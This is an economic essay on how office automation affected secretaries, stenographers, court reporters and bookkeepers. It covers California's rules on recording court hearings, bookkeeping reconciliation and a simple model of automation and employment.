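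Automation also took over many of secretaries' duties besides typing. Voicemail took messages, search replaced much of the filing, and shared calendars let people arrange their own meetings. Companies could respond by assigning each secretary to more bosses, but they could hardly do this with typists, because typing pools already served the whole office.

Mary Murphree found that the number of bosses a secretary had was critical to whether new equipment made the work more or less challenging, according to Hartmann (1987) in *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*, a volume of studies for the National Research Council. In nearly all cases, the relationship between boss and secretary still depended on traditional gender roles. Firms could therefore change the machines and the tasks while secretaries continued to serve their bosses.

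Legal Times (2003) reported that many law firms had raised the number of lawyers per secretary, though few had looked closely at what their secretaries did. *Technology changes expectations for legal support staff* (Kirkwood, 2015) reports that many of the Maryland firms interviewed employed one secretary for every three or four lawyers, where one for every one or two had been normal. At those ratios, a firm with 100 lawyers would once have needed 50 to 100 secretaries and would now need 25 to 33, a cut of between a third and three-quarters, though every lawyer would still share a secretary. The firms' accounts are informal, but one firm said it had cut secretarial support by more than a third in ten years because most of its litigators created and edited their own documents.

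The secretaries who stayed did different work. Kirkwood's interviewees said that secretaries now did research and drafted simple documents, and that firms hired for software skills because hardly anyone wanted to learn typing. The ABA Journal's *Sea Change in Legal Secretary Job Duties* reports that secretaries were taking over legal database searches from paralegals, who often cost more. It describes Bonnie Rae, a secretary with thirty years of experience, who sent email and kept the electronic calendar for a retired senior lawyer. The new associates did those tasks themselves, and she taught them how a law firm operates.

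Secretaries have lost nearly half their jobs since 1980, by household counts. Most of that loss came after 2004, when most typing jobs had already gone. This timing fits the difference between the two occupations' tasks. Personal computers took over typing first, and secretaries' other duties became self-service later, as email, online booking and shared calendars spread.

The BLS sorts secretaries into executive, legal and medical secretaries and a general group for everyone else. Manthorpe's estimate that secretaries make up 1.1% of the workforce counts only the general group, about 1.79 million people in 2023. The other three groups together are about as large, so the share in the agency's counts is around 2%. *The CEO who vowed to ‘fire anyone who doesn’t use AI’* (Savage, 2026) reports that BLS economists expect the number of medical secretaries to grow by 4% by 2034 and the rest of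 the occupation to keep shrinking. Medical secretaries have the same software as the others, but their number is growing because the health care industry is growing.

### Did it save money to make professionals type?

Cutting secretaries reduced one part of the payroll, but it moved their work to people who earned more. Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, tried to measure the result. Beginning in 1985, he did twenty case studies in departments of five large American corporations, at first to find out whether their new office computers were worth the money. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* summarizes Sassone's 1992 article.

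Sassone recorded how much time people spent on work at each skill level and found that managers and professionals spent a surprising amount of time on work that lower-paid staff could have done. In one marketing department, senior people spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. Bankers at a large commercial bank spent more than a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients. Sassone named computers as a major cause, because they let professionals do administrative tasks that had once needed support staff.

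He then compared a typical department with one where people spent more of their time on the work they had trained for. He estimated that the typical department could save more than 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year, by employing fewer professionals and more support staff.

An example with invented numbers shows where a saving of that size could come from. Suppose ten bankers each spend a quarter of their time on clerical work, which adds up to two and a half full-time jobs. If the bank replaces two and a half bankers with the same number of clerks at half the salary, it gets the same work done for the salaries of 8.75 bankers, a saving of 12.5%. If it hires the clerks and keeps all ten bankers, its payroll goes up, and it gains only if the bankers can fill the extra time with useful work.

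By Sassone's estimate, moving the work to professionals did not save money. But he projected the saving from a comparison between departments, and the projection assumes that firms could delegate clerical tasks without spending much time explaining and checking them. That is doubtful for a short letter, which may take less time to type than to dictate. Most of his examples were also tasks other than typing, such as making charts and answering client inquiries. These took long enough to be worth delegating, though charts have become much easier to make since the 1980s. His evidence is stronger against cutting support staff in general than against letting authors type.

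Employers kept cutting secretarial jobs for three decades after he published. If his estimate was right, they passed up a large saving. One possible reason is that budgets include secretaries' salaries but not the time bankers lose to clerical work. Employers may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that better software would soon reduce the clerical work that professionals had taken on.

### Will the remaining secretaries disappear?

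Deming expects administrative assistants and financial clerks to vanish. In his Forked Lightning essay, he argues that their entire purpose is to make it cheaper to transmit and store information, and that AI will eventually bring the cost of routine information processing close to zero, leaving little reason to employ them. He compares them with farm workers, who mostly disappeared after machines supplied the physical power that had limited food production, because people need only so much food. He adds that only high-level executives now have their own assistants.

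Robbins, a humanities dean at the University of Utah, made the opposite forecast in a guest post on the economics newsletter Noahpinion in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. She expects AI to bury important people in messages, many of them wrong. She predicts that they will need a trusted person to sort through the messages, and that the secretary's old role as "keeper of secrets" will return as a well-paid job. She thinks getting rid of secretaries was a mistake, since most professionals do secretarial work badly, especially the filing.

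Deming and Robbins describe different parts of the job. Deming's account fits the typist almost perfectly, but it leaves out the tact and discretion that Robbins puts first. Work requiring those qualities kept the secretarial occupation alive through the personal computer, but it did not protect the number of jobs. A 1986 National Academies report, quoted by Manthorpe, concluded that the variety of secretaries' tasks and their personal relationships at work had prevented much displacement and would continue to do so. The report correctly predicted that this work would survive, but it overestimated how many people employers would need to do it.

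Robbins's forecast has a similar problem. Email had already made messages almost free to send, and professionals received far more of them, but employers did not hire secretaries to sort the mail. She could reply that AI-written messages are less reliable and need a more careful reader. But AI can also do some of the sorting, which earlier software did poorly.

Reports from 2026 support both sides. Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, told Savage that AI tools now take her meeting notes, and that work which once took her hours takes less than five minutes. Oana Manolache, the head of a webinar company, has threatened to fire anyone who doesn't use AI, but she says it could not replace her assistant, Stephanie Martinez. Martinez uses AI for notes and meeting preparation, manages most of the invoices, and once had AI search the company's correspondence for customers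 likely to write good reviews. She works from El Salvador through an agency that supplies Latin American assistants mainly to American technology companies, so an American count of secretaries would not include her job even though AI has not replaced her.

Robbins's calculation helps to show how large a revival could be. To pay for herself, a secretary who earns $120,000 and works for one executive on $1.5 million has to save that executive 8% of a sixty-hour week, or about five hours. In general, a secretary with salary *S* who serves *n* bosses, each earning *B*, must save each of them a share of their time equal to *S*/(*nB*). At the median secretary's pay of $47,460, a single manager on $150,000 would have to save 32% of the week, or nineteen hours. If four such managers share her, each needs to save a little under five hours.

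The formula counts only salaries and values every hour saved at the boss's average pay, but it explains why law firms spread their secretaries more thinly and why top executives kept theirs. The two forecasts differ on how AI will change the number of hours a secretary can save her boss. If AI answers mail and arranges meetings well enough, she can save fewer hours and needs more bosses, or higher-paid ones, to be worth hiring. She can save more hours if AI mostly adds to the mail.

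## Why did office stenographers vanish while court reporters survived?

Office stenographers and court reporters had the same basic skill of taking down speech about as fast as people talked and later turning their notes into ordinary text. Most office stenographers' jobs had disappeared by 1980, but court reporters are still working, and California's courts complain that they cannot hire enough. Recording machines could capture speech in both settings. Offices could use them freely, but in many courts the law restricted who or what could make the record.

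### How shorthand works

People write by hand at about 30 words a minute and speak at about 150, so an hour of continuous speech would take about five hours to write out. Shorthand narrows the gap by reducing what the writer has to put on paper. In Gregg shorthand, probably the best-known system, the writer records sounds instead of spellings and abbreviates common words, so that "can" becomes "k". Deming's essay in Forked Lightning puts the speed of Gregg at 100 words a minute or more. That was enough for business letters, because a manager could slow down or repeat a sentence, but witnesses under questioning are less likely to do so.

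The stenotype, a descendant of the shorthand machine that Miles Bartholomew invented in 1879, is faster than handwritten shorthand because the operator presses several keys at once, writing "cat" in one stroke by pressing K, A and T together. Skilled operators reach up to 300 words a minute, twice the speed of ordinary speech. Deming writes that court reporters still use Gregg, but by his own figures most people writing shorthand by hand cannot keep up with an average speaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* mentions three methods: stenotype machines, digital recorders, and "steno masks", covered microphones into which the reporter quietly repeats what everyone says.

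Gregg shorthand takes months to learn, and people who have not learned it cannot read it. An office that relied on shorthand therefore needed a trained stenographer both to take down the words and to type them up. This made stenographers hard to replace until there was another way to record speech.

### What the dictation machine changed

With a dictation machine, the manager could record a letter alone, at any hour, and anyone who could type could transcribe it, so the employer could hire from a much larger group of people. A stenographer who wrote 100 words a minute and typed 50 would spend three minutes taking down a 300-word letter and another six typing it. A typist working from a recording would need only the six minutes, and she wouldn't have to wait while the manager thought or answered the telephone.

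Offices had recorders long before stenographers disappeared. Leffingwell's 1920s plan for typing pools relied on wax cylinders. Hunt and Hunt's census counts, adjusted to the 1970 job categories, show a steep later decline in stenographers. They attribute it to better dictation equipment and to changes in the habits of the people who dictated.

| Year | Stenographers | Secretaries | Secretaries per stenographer |
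|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 429,000 | 1,006,000 | 2.3 |
| 1960 | 283,000 | 1,539,000 | 5.4 |
| 1970 | 136,000 | 2,876,000 | 21 |
| 1980 | 92,000 | 4,058,000 | 44 |

Some of the decline in stenographers was a change of title. Secretaries gained about three million jobs while stenographers lost 338,000, so every lost stenographer job could have become a secretarial one. The 1950 figure is doubtful, but the number of stenographers also fell by two-thirds between 1960 and 1980.

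Stenographers who became secretaries do not seem to have kept the same job under a new name. Kleinschrod cited a finding that secretaries spent about 2% of their time taking dictation. Across all 2.9 million secretaries in 1970, that equals the working time of fewer than 60,000 people. The true share may have been several times higher, but dictation would still have been a small part of the job. Retitling probably explains a good deal of what happened to the people, but it explains much less of the decline of shorthand as full-time office work.

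Hunt and Hunt's list of clerical occupations has no separate entry for court reporters, so some of the stenographers remaining in 1980 may have worked in courts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 17,700 court reporters and captioners (captioners produce live text for deaf and hard-of-hearing people). Even if all of them count as stenographers, that is 96% fewer than in 1950.

### Why a court needs the exact words

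A business letter only has to convey what the manager meant, but a court transcript has to contain what people actually said, because a higher court may use it to decide whether the trial judge made a mistake. Appeal courts presume that the judgment was correct, and the person appealing has to show the error from the record. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* (2026), Chief Justice Guerrero of the California Supreme Court repeats the court's earlier warning that the lack of a verbatim record will "frequently be fatal" to a claim of error. California lets the parties reconstruct a hearing afterward as a condensed narrative, with the trial judge settling any disputes, but Guerrero considers this too cumbersome and too flawed to replace transcripts generally.

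Making the record also involves tasks that a typist working from a recording cannot do. Court reporters identify each speaker and note nods and other gestures that an audio recording misses. They stop lawyers who talk over each other and ask people to repeat what nobody could hear. They also read testimony back on request and keep an index of the exhibits.

The law also relies on a person to vouch for the transcript. Under the federal statute on court reporters, a transcript certified by the reporter, or by another person the court designates, counts as correct unless a party shows otherwise. Many states require reporters to have a license or professional certificate, and applicants usually must pass a speed and accuracy test. Training programs typically take two or three years.

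California wrote shorthand into its law. In 1861, eighteen years before Bartholomew's machine, its legislature directed reporters to "take down in short hand" the testimony and rulings in a civil case whenever either side asked. The current statute still uses the word "shorthand".

### Is there a shortage of court reporters?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to stay at 17,700 until 2034, with about 1,700 openings a year, or nearly one job in ten, mostly to replace people who leave. Data USA's *Court reporters and simultaneous captioners* gives a higher count for 2024, 23,550 workers, and an average age of 49. People usually have to seek out training for this work, so a wave of retirees would be hard to replace quickly.

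Pay is mixed evidence of a shortage. Court reporters' median pay was $67,310 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. Wagedex, which compiles the bureau's pay data, puts the median at $72,420 a year later, up 20.4% from 2019. Pay in the typical occupation rose 24.5% over the same period. If courts and law firms nationwide were competing for too few reporters, reporters' pay should have risen faster than that. The shortage may be regional, or courts with fixed budgets may be unable to offer more. Pay is highest, at $116,020, in California, where the reported shortage is also severe.

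The California Access to Justice Commission estimated that more than a million civil, family and probate hearings took place in the year to March 2024 without any means of producing an official transcript. That was over 70% of the hearings in those categories. The Los Angeles County court counted more than 332,000 hearings without a verbatim record in 2023.

Courts and reporters disagree about why many courtrooms lack a reporter. Court administrators point to a long decline in the number of licensed reporters and say that their recruiting has failed. The reporters' associations blame poor management and the courts' spending choices. In 2018 the California Supreme Court attributed the removal of reporters from many civil courtrooms to a decade of budget cuts, which favors the associations' account of how the problem began. But courts may not be able to solve the problem now by hiring, because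 a decade of job cuts would have given students little reason to spend two or three years learning the skill.

### Where courts may record instead

Federal courts can choose how to make their official records, and many state courts also make theirs electronically. California has been much more restrictive, as the rules after the August 2026 ruling show.

| Type of case | How the court may make the official record |
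|---|---|
| Federal cases | Shorthand, mechanical means, sound recording or any other method |
| California misdemeanors, minor infractions and lower-value civil cases | Court reporter, or recording if no reporter is available |
| Other California civil cases, including family and probate | Court reporter, or, since August 2026, recording if no reporter is available and a party cannot afford a private one |
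| California felonies | Court reporter |

According to *A Day Without a Court Reporter*, California's legislature approved a pilot of recording in 1985. It ran for about 17 years in municipal courts and six in some superior courts, which handle more serious cases. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, judged the pilot a success, but the ban on recording most cases remained. CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026) reports that reporters' unions have fought for years to limit recording to a few types of case.

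By September 2024 the Los Angeles court had recording equipment in nearly all its courtrooms, but the law barred its use in most civil hearings. The court authorized its judges to record anyway when a case involved fundamental rights, such as child custody, and a party could not get a court reporter. Courts in Santa Clara and Contra Costa counties followed. In December two legal aid organizations petitioned the state supreme court. One of them, the Family Violence Appellate Project, said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors who wanted to appeal but had no record of their hearings.

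In June 2026, the organizations' lawyer, Sonya Winner, told the California Supreme Court that the most vulnerable litigants were paying "an intolerable price" (Law360, *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*, 2026). The court ruled unanimously for the organizations on August 10. In all civil cases, whether or not they involve fundamental rights, courts must now give a party who cannot afford a private reporter some way to obtain a verbatim record, and must use recording if they have no reporter to send.

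The court relied on its old common-law power to excuse poor litigants from expenses that would keep them out of court, and did not strike down the ban. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), a commentary by appellate lawyers, describes the opinion as a warning to the legislature not to reverse it. The commentary also notes that a poor litigant with a recording still has no transcript, and that the court has not settled when the state must pay for one. In November, Dangelantonio (2026), in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*, reported that people in certain LA County cases could now request an official audio record.

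### How accurate is the alternative?

The reporters' associations argued that recording is a poor substitute for a reporter. Several reporters and a family lawyer told the court that microphones miss some speakers, that long passages are unintelligible, and that the staff meant to watch the equipment have other duties. The organizations seeking recordings replied that the comparison was irrelevant because their clients were getting no record at all. Guerrero agreed that any recording is better than nothing and declined to decide which is more accurate. The opinion gives no error rate for either method.

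The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. It adds up the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides the total by the number of words people actually spoke:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

At a 1% error rate, an hour of testimony with 9,000 words would contain about 90 errors. Most might be harmless, but leaving out "not" counts as a single error and can reverse the meaning of an answer. A court would therefore need to know which words are mistranscribed, and for which speakers, as well as the average error rate.

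Recording and automatic transcription are often discussed together, but they raise different problems. If a court keeps the audio, a person can check a doubtful passage in the transcript, whether a human or a machine typed it. Shorthand notes alone don't allow this. But a recording cannot recover what the microphone missed, whereas a reporter in the room could have asked the witness to repeat it. The reporters' complaint about inattentive staff is therefore their strongest, although it concerns how courts run the equipment, and courts could assign someone to watch it.

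Courts are considering automatic transcription too. Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes it as a promising way to make transcripts easier to get. The technology has spread more easily where nobody needs an official record. Probation officers in England and Wales use an AI tool called Justice Transcribe to take notes of their meetings, which could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, according to a government audit case study covered in Scottish Legal News' *England*. Officers can correct any mistakes they find in those notes, so errors are less serious than in a transcript on which an appeal depends.

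### Protection by difficulty and protection by law

Office shorthand was hard to learn, as court reporting is. That difficulty kept other clerks from taking stenographers' jobs, but it didn't protect stenographers from being replaced by recorders, which captured speech without shorthand. Apart from the law, courtrooms differed from offices because they needed somebody present to identify speakers and interrupt them. That person doesn't need to use a stenotype. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' category of court reporters includes people who run digital recorders and take notes on who is speaking.

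The Los Angeles courtrooms are the best evidence that the law mattered separately from the technology. The court had recording equipment in place and wanted to use it, but the statute did not allow it. The statute also created no jobs in those rooms, because it could not make the court hire reporters. In hundreds of thousands of hearings, neither a person nor a machine made a record.

California's ban on recording in court also does not protect jobs outside the courtroom. About half of court reporters and captioners work for state and local governments. Most of the others are freelancers or work for business support firms, taking pretrial testimony for lawyers or captioning broadcasts and meetings. Licensing rules may protect some of those jobs.

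Since August, a California court that cannot provide a reporter must record civil hearings for anyone who is unable to pay, but a court that can provide one still may not record most civil hearings. The reporters' associations therefore have a strong interest in increasing the number of reporters. They told the court that more were coming through licenses for people qualified in other states, a trial of remote reporting, and certification of "voice writers", who use the steno mask. Voice writers need much less training than stenotype operators, so if they fill the vacancies, the licensed occupation will have kept more of its work by making its skill easier to learn.

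## Why did bookkeepers survive as an occupation?

No law kept machines out of bookkeeping, as one kept recorders out of California's courtrooms, and most bookkeepers have never needed a license. Employers began using machines before 1900, yet the United States still has about twice as many bookkeepers as in 1950. Machines took over the arithmetic, then the copying, then much of the checking. They handled ordinary transactions well, but in most firms the bookkeeper still had to deal with the unusual ones.

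### A bookkeeper's tasks around 1900

Most business accounts use double entry, in which the bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. If a shop sells $40 of paint on credit, the bookkeeper debits the customer's account, because the customer now owes $40, and credits the sales account. Total debits should equal total credits, and the bookkeeper can check this at any time with a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account.

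The table follows the work in order, from the sales slip to the conversation with the owner.

| Task | How a bookkeeper did it by hand | What later took over much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Wrote each sale, bill and payment in a journal, in order of date | Links to sales systems and banks |
| Post | Copied each entry to the page for its account in the ledger | Bookkeeping machines, then computers |
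| Total | Added up each account | Adding machines |
| Reconcile | Compared the ledger with the bank's and suppliers' records | Accounting software, where the records match |
| Find errors | Traced each difference back to the original slip | Software, for arithmetic and copying errors |
| Prepare statements | Wrote out customers' monthly bills and the firm's profit and balance sheet | Bookkeeping machines for the bills, software for the rest |
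| Advise the owner | Warned about late payers or a shortage of cash | Spreadsheets, for the calculations only |

Copying and adding took up much of a bookkeeper's day, but both depended on decisions the bookkeeper made while recording, such as which account to post a payment to. Choosing the right account requires knowing what the payment was for. A machine could add a column correctly and still produce a wrong balance if the bookkeeper had chosen the wrong account.

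### The women who ran the machines

Adding machines became common in American offices between 1885 and 1915. The bookkeeping machine combined an adding machine with a typewriter. The operator put in a customer's ledger card and monthly statement and typed the new entry. The machine printed the entry on both, calculated the new balance, and listed the entry on a proof sheet, which the operator could compare with the day's total. Typing an entry once therefore covered posting, totaling and part of the billing.

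Running the machines took training, but much less than keeping a set of books. *An Introduction to Mechanical Accounting Methods*, a 1955 manual, covers posting, proof and customers' statements, then the use of the machines for suppliers' bills, payroll and stock. By then, some schools offered courses on the machines alone. A large firm could hire people to post accounts all day and leave the general ledger, corrections and advice to a smaller senior staff.

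Women largely got the machine jobs, and men the senior ones. The historian Sharon Hartman Strom studied bookkeeping between 1910 and 1950 for Hartmann's volume on women and office technology. Over those years, the number of bookkeepers rose and women became the majority. Their work was increasingly tied to machines, and they had less chance of promotion. Strom gives as much weight to how employers reorganized the work as to the machines.

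Women were entering offices before bookkeeping machines spread. They made up 2.5% of American clerical workers in 1870 and 30% in 1900, according to Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*. Those figures include typists, so they don't show how quickly women entered bookkeeping in particular. Wootton and Kemmerer (1996), in *The Changing Genderization of Bookkeeping in the United States, 1870–1930*, attribute bookkeeping's shift from men to women to economic, social and educational forces acting while accounting became a separate profession. Accountants took over much of the work of interpreting the books, which had once been the bookkeeper's route to a senior position.

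The technology analyst Benedict Evans notes in *Predicting AI job exposure* that the occupation "billing, posting and calculating machine operator" appeared in census statistics for a decade or so and then disappeared. Firms still posted accounts and sent out bills, but they no longer needed operators to feed in ledger cards once computers stored every balance and updated it automatically.

It is less clear how many people lost their jobs. Evans suggests that a stock clerk might have become a posting machine operator when the firm bought the machine, and a stock clerk again when software replaced the machine. There is also no consistent count of operators from their peak to the present, so the four-fifths threshold for a vanished occupation is hard to apply. The closest surviving title, a catch-all for operators of office machines other than computers, had only 25,800 jobs in 2025, according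 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Like the typists in a pool, the operators had little else to do when their main task ended.

### Why the first computers did not reduce the number of bookkeepers

Large firms moved much of their record-keeping to punched cards and later to computers. A keypunch operator, usually a woman, typed each transaction on a machine that recorded it as holes in a card. Other machines sorted the cards by account, added the amounts and printed the results. When companies bought computers in the 1950s and 1960s, they mostly used them for the same work, such as payroll, billing and inventory.

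Many people expected heavy losses of clerical jobs in the 1960s. Hunt and Hunt note that these losses did not happen, and the number of bookkeepers more than doubled between 1950 and 1980. One reason may be that early computers saved less labor than their buyers hoped. Hunt and Hunt found no productivity trend in finance and insurance, although both industries had invested heavily in office technology. Workers still had to type in data and track down errors. Firms may also have used computers to keep more records, which would have hidden any labor savings.

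Small firms also needed bookkeepers but could not afford a mainframe, so they had to wait for the personal computer. With it, one person could enter a transaction once, and the program would post it, total it and carry it through to the financial statements. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* finds that integrated sales and bookkeeping systems have since taken over much of the work of recording transactions and handling bills owed and due, which employers used to hire financial clerks to do.

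### Closing the books for June

At the end of each month, a bookkeeper checks that the accounts are complete and correct, then prepares the financial statements. Suppose a paint wholesaler's cash account shows $18,240 on June 30, while its bank statement shows $19,215.

| | Wholesaler's books | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on June 30 | $18,240 | $19,215 |
| Deposit the bank has not yet credited | | +$1,150 |
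| Checks suppliers have not yet cashed | | −$1,625 |
| Bank fee | −$35 | |
| Payment a customer sent straight to the bank | +$580 | |
| Check for $572 entered as $527 | −$45 | |
| Corrected balance | $18,740 | $18,740 |

A bookkeeper working by hand first finishes posting the month's entries, adds up each account and takes a trial balance. The trial balance does not reveal that she recorded a $572 check as $527, because she entered the wrong amount as both a debit and a credit, so the totals still match. She finds the mistake only by comparing her cash account with the bank statement, line by line.

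After she has accounted for the deposit, the uncashed checks, the fee and the customer's payment, the two balances still differ by $45. An experienced bookkeeper notices that 45 is divisible by nine. If someone swaps two neighboring digits *a* and *b*, the amount changes by a multiple of nine:

(10*a* + *b*) − (10*b* + *a*) = 9(*a* − *b*)

Swapping the digits 7 and 2 creates a difference of 9 × 5 = 45, so the bookkeeper first looks for an entry with swapped digits. After correcting it, she copies the balances into the profit statement and the balance sheet.

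Accounting software does most of this work throughout the month. A bank feed copies each payment from the bank's records into the program, which looks for an entry with the same amount. The program lists the deposit and the uncashed checks as not yet cleared by the bank. It assigns the fee to the same account as last month's. It finds no entry for the $572 payment and leaves the $527 entry unmatched, so the mistake is easy to see. Posting, totals and statements need no further work.

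Several items can still hold up the close:

- **A dispute.** The customer who sent $580 owed $640. He says that one case of paint arrived damaged and that he will not pay the other $60 for it. Someone has to find out whether this is true and decide whether to forgive the $60 or ask for it.
- **An ambiguous classification.** The wholesaler paid $2,400 for a new engine for its van. If this is a repair, the whole cost reduces June's profit. If it extends the life of the van, the wholesaler may spread the cost over, say, four years, at $50 a month. A profit of $3,000 before the engine becomes $600 in one case and $2,950 in the other.
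- **A missing document.** The bank feed includes a card payment of $310 to a department store. It gives the amount and the date, but not whether the owner bought shelves for the warehouse or a birthday present.
- **Responsibility for the result.** The owner will use the figures in a tax return and perhaps a loan application. If they are wrong, the tax office or the bank will want an explanation from a person.

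Not all of these call for judgment. The $310 payment may need only a telephone call, although the bookkeeper has to know whom to ask and the owner has to answer. An accounting rule may settle the engine item once somebody knows exactly what the mechanic did. These items are hard for the software mainly because the owner, the customer and the mechanic have information that is not in the books or the bank's records.

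This also explains how the occupation could survive while the number of bookkeepers fell. If the program handles 380 of a firm's 400 monthly transactions, the other 20 still need a bookkeeper, but perhaps for two days a month instead of ten. A small firm can then hire someone part-time or share a bookkeeper with other firms. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 14% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks work in professional and technical services, which include firms that keep other companies' books.

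### Did spreadsheets replace 400,000 bookkeepers with 600,000 accountants?

A popular account attributes most of the change in bookkeeping, good and bad, to the electronic spreadsheet. In the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, Financial Times columnist Tim Harford writes that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980.

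Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, thought of VisiCalc, an electronic spreadsheet, while watching a professor rework figures on a blackboard. It went on sale in October 1979. Each cell of an electronic spreadsheet can hold a formula that refers to other cells, so changing one number recalculates everything that depends on it. According to Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant and VisiCalc's first registered owner, one change to a paper spreadsheet could take a day of erasing and adding again (Goldstein 2015, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*).

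Harford credits the figures to *Planet Money*, a National Public Radio (NPR) program. In a column quoted in Naughton's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, he says they cover the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, which would end around 2014. *Planet Money* reporter Goldstein made the same point on air in February 2015, but said only that software replaced "lots of" bookkeepers and accounting clerks while the number of accountants rose. The notes to the program's longer episode, NPR's *Spreadsheets* (2015), give no figures either. None of these accounts identifies the official statistics behind the two figures.

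The loss of about 400,000 clerks is plausible. The three available counts for 1980 exceed the 1.53 million bookkeeping jobs of 2025 by between about 270,000 and 410,000. But these counts come from different kinds of survey, and a comparison that stays closer to one source gives a larger loss. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* reports a finding by MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell by a third between 1980 and 2018. A third of the 1.83 million in the 1980 census is about 600,000.

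The gain in accountants depends heavily on the year the comparison ends. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis that found the country lost 340,000 accountants in five years, leaving 1.6 million. That loss reduced the gain since 1980, whatever its exact size, by the same amount. Part of the cause may be that fewer people were training as accountants. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter find that accounting majors fell from 22% of undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021.

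Some of the apparent shift from clerks to accountants may also be the "title exaggeration" that Hunt and Hunt noticed in household surveys. A bookkeeper who began calling herself an accountant would count as one bookkeeping job lost and one accounting job gained, even if her work stayed the same.

The larger problem is the claim that spreadsheets caused the job losses. A paper spreadsheet was mostly a planning tool. Steven Levy's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, a 1984 article that inspired the *Planet Money* episode, describes filling one in as a dull chore for accountants, junior analysts or secretaries. Bookkeepers spent much more of their time recording and posting transactions, and firms mostly moved that work to accounting programs, some of which existed before VisiCalc. Spreadsheets probably eliminated some bookkeeping jobs, but attributing all 400,000 losses to them ignores the effect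 of accounting software.

Spreadsheets more plausibly explain some of the new accounting jobs. Sneider's clients began asking what would happen if they cut a price or borrowed more, because he could now answer in seconds. Evans argues more generally that people buy more financial analysis when it becomes cheaper. But he also points out that regulatory changes created new accounting requirements and a surge in the hiring of certified accountants. Nobody has worked out how many of the 600,000 jobs were due to each cause.

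Even if both numbers are right, the new jobs did not replace the old ones for most of the people who lost them. Accountants usually need a bachelor's degree, while bookkeeping clerks usually need only some college courses. Some clerks become accountants, but they have to go back to school first.

### Bookkeeping, payroll and accounting jobs today

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects bookkeeping to keep shrinking slowly. The table's figures come from the Bureau's list of fastest declining occupations, its *Occupations with the largest job declines*, and its *Accountants and Auditors*. The figures for accountants start a year earlier than the others.

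| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | −5.6% | $50,670 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 (2025) | −15.9% | $58,260 |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 (2025) | −25.5% | $41,340 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | +5% | $83,680 |

Payroll clerks earn more than bookkeeping clerks, yet the bureau expects their jobs to disappear almost three times as fast. Payroll is a narrower job that follows the same steps every payday, and much of it is applying tax and overtime rules. Data entry keyers, whose job is the narrowest of the three, face the steepest fall. The pattern matches what happened to the machine operators, although these are forecasts and the bureau may be assuming that narrow jobs are easier to automate.

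The occupation "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" includes both broad and narrow jobs. Some bookkeepers, known as "full-charge" bookkeepers, keep all of an organization's accounts. Accounting clerks, who typically work for larger companies, may handle only the bills the company owes or only the payments due to it. Auditing clerks correct small errors themselves but usually refer large discrepancies to accountants or other senior staff. A clerk who only enters suppliers' bills has more in common with the old machine operators than with a full-charge bookkeeper, and the average for the whole occupation may hide a much faster decline in jobs like this.

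The bureau projects about 144,100 openings a year for these clerks, all to replace people who retire or change occupations. It expects the remaining clerks to spend less time entering data and more time analyzing clients' books and suggesting savings. Bookkeepers would then regain some of the advisory work that accountants took over a century ago. But accountants can do this work too, and according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they already use generative AI mainly for bookkeeping.

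## What happens to the rest of a job when part of it is automated?

Suppose accounting software cuts a small firm's bookkeeping from ten days a month to two. Four out of five bookkeepers lose their work if firms want no more bookkeeping than before, but none do if the lower price leads firms to buy five times as much. The outcome also depends on how managers divide the remaining tasks among the staff, and on whether those tasks are harder or easier than the ones the software took over, because that determines who can do them.

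### How automation can add jobs

Suppose a service costs 1 to produce and the whole cost is labor. A machine takes over a share *s* of the labor and does it at *m* times what the labor cost. People still do 1 − *s* of the work, so the service now costs (1 − *s*) + *s*·*m*. If the machine takes over half the labor at a tenth of the cost, the service costs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

Demand elasticity, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Assume that employers pass the whole saving on to customers, that wages do not change, and that the elasticity is the same at every price. Customers then buy [(1 − *s*) + *s*·*m*]^(−ε) times as much as before. Multiplying this by the labor that each unit still needs gives employment relative to its starting level:

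relative employment = (1 − *s*) × [(1 − *s*) + *s*·*m*]^(−ε)

The table uses a machine that costs a tenth as much as labor (*m* = 0.1).

| Share of labor automated | Price | Employment if ε = 1.5 | Employment if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 78% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

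With the higher elasticity, the occupation grows until machines do 78% of the work. It then shrinks, falling below its original size at about 94%. Early growth is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when machines reach the last few tasks. Employment of American telephone operators followed a similar path, although the slow spread of dial equipment also helped delay its decline.

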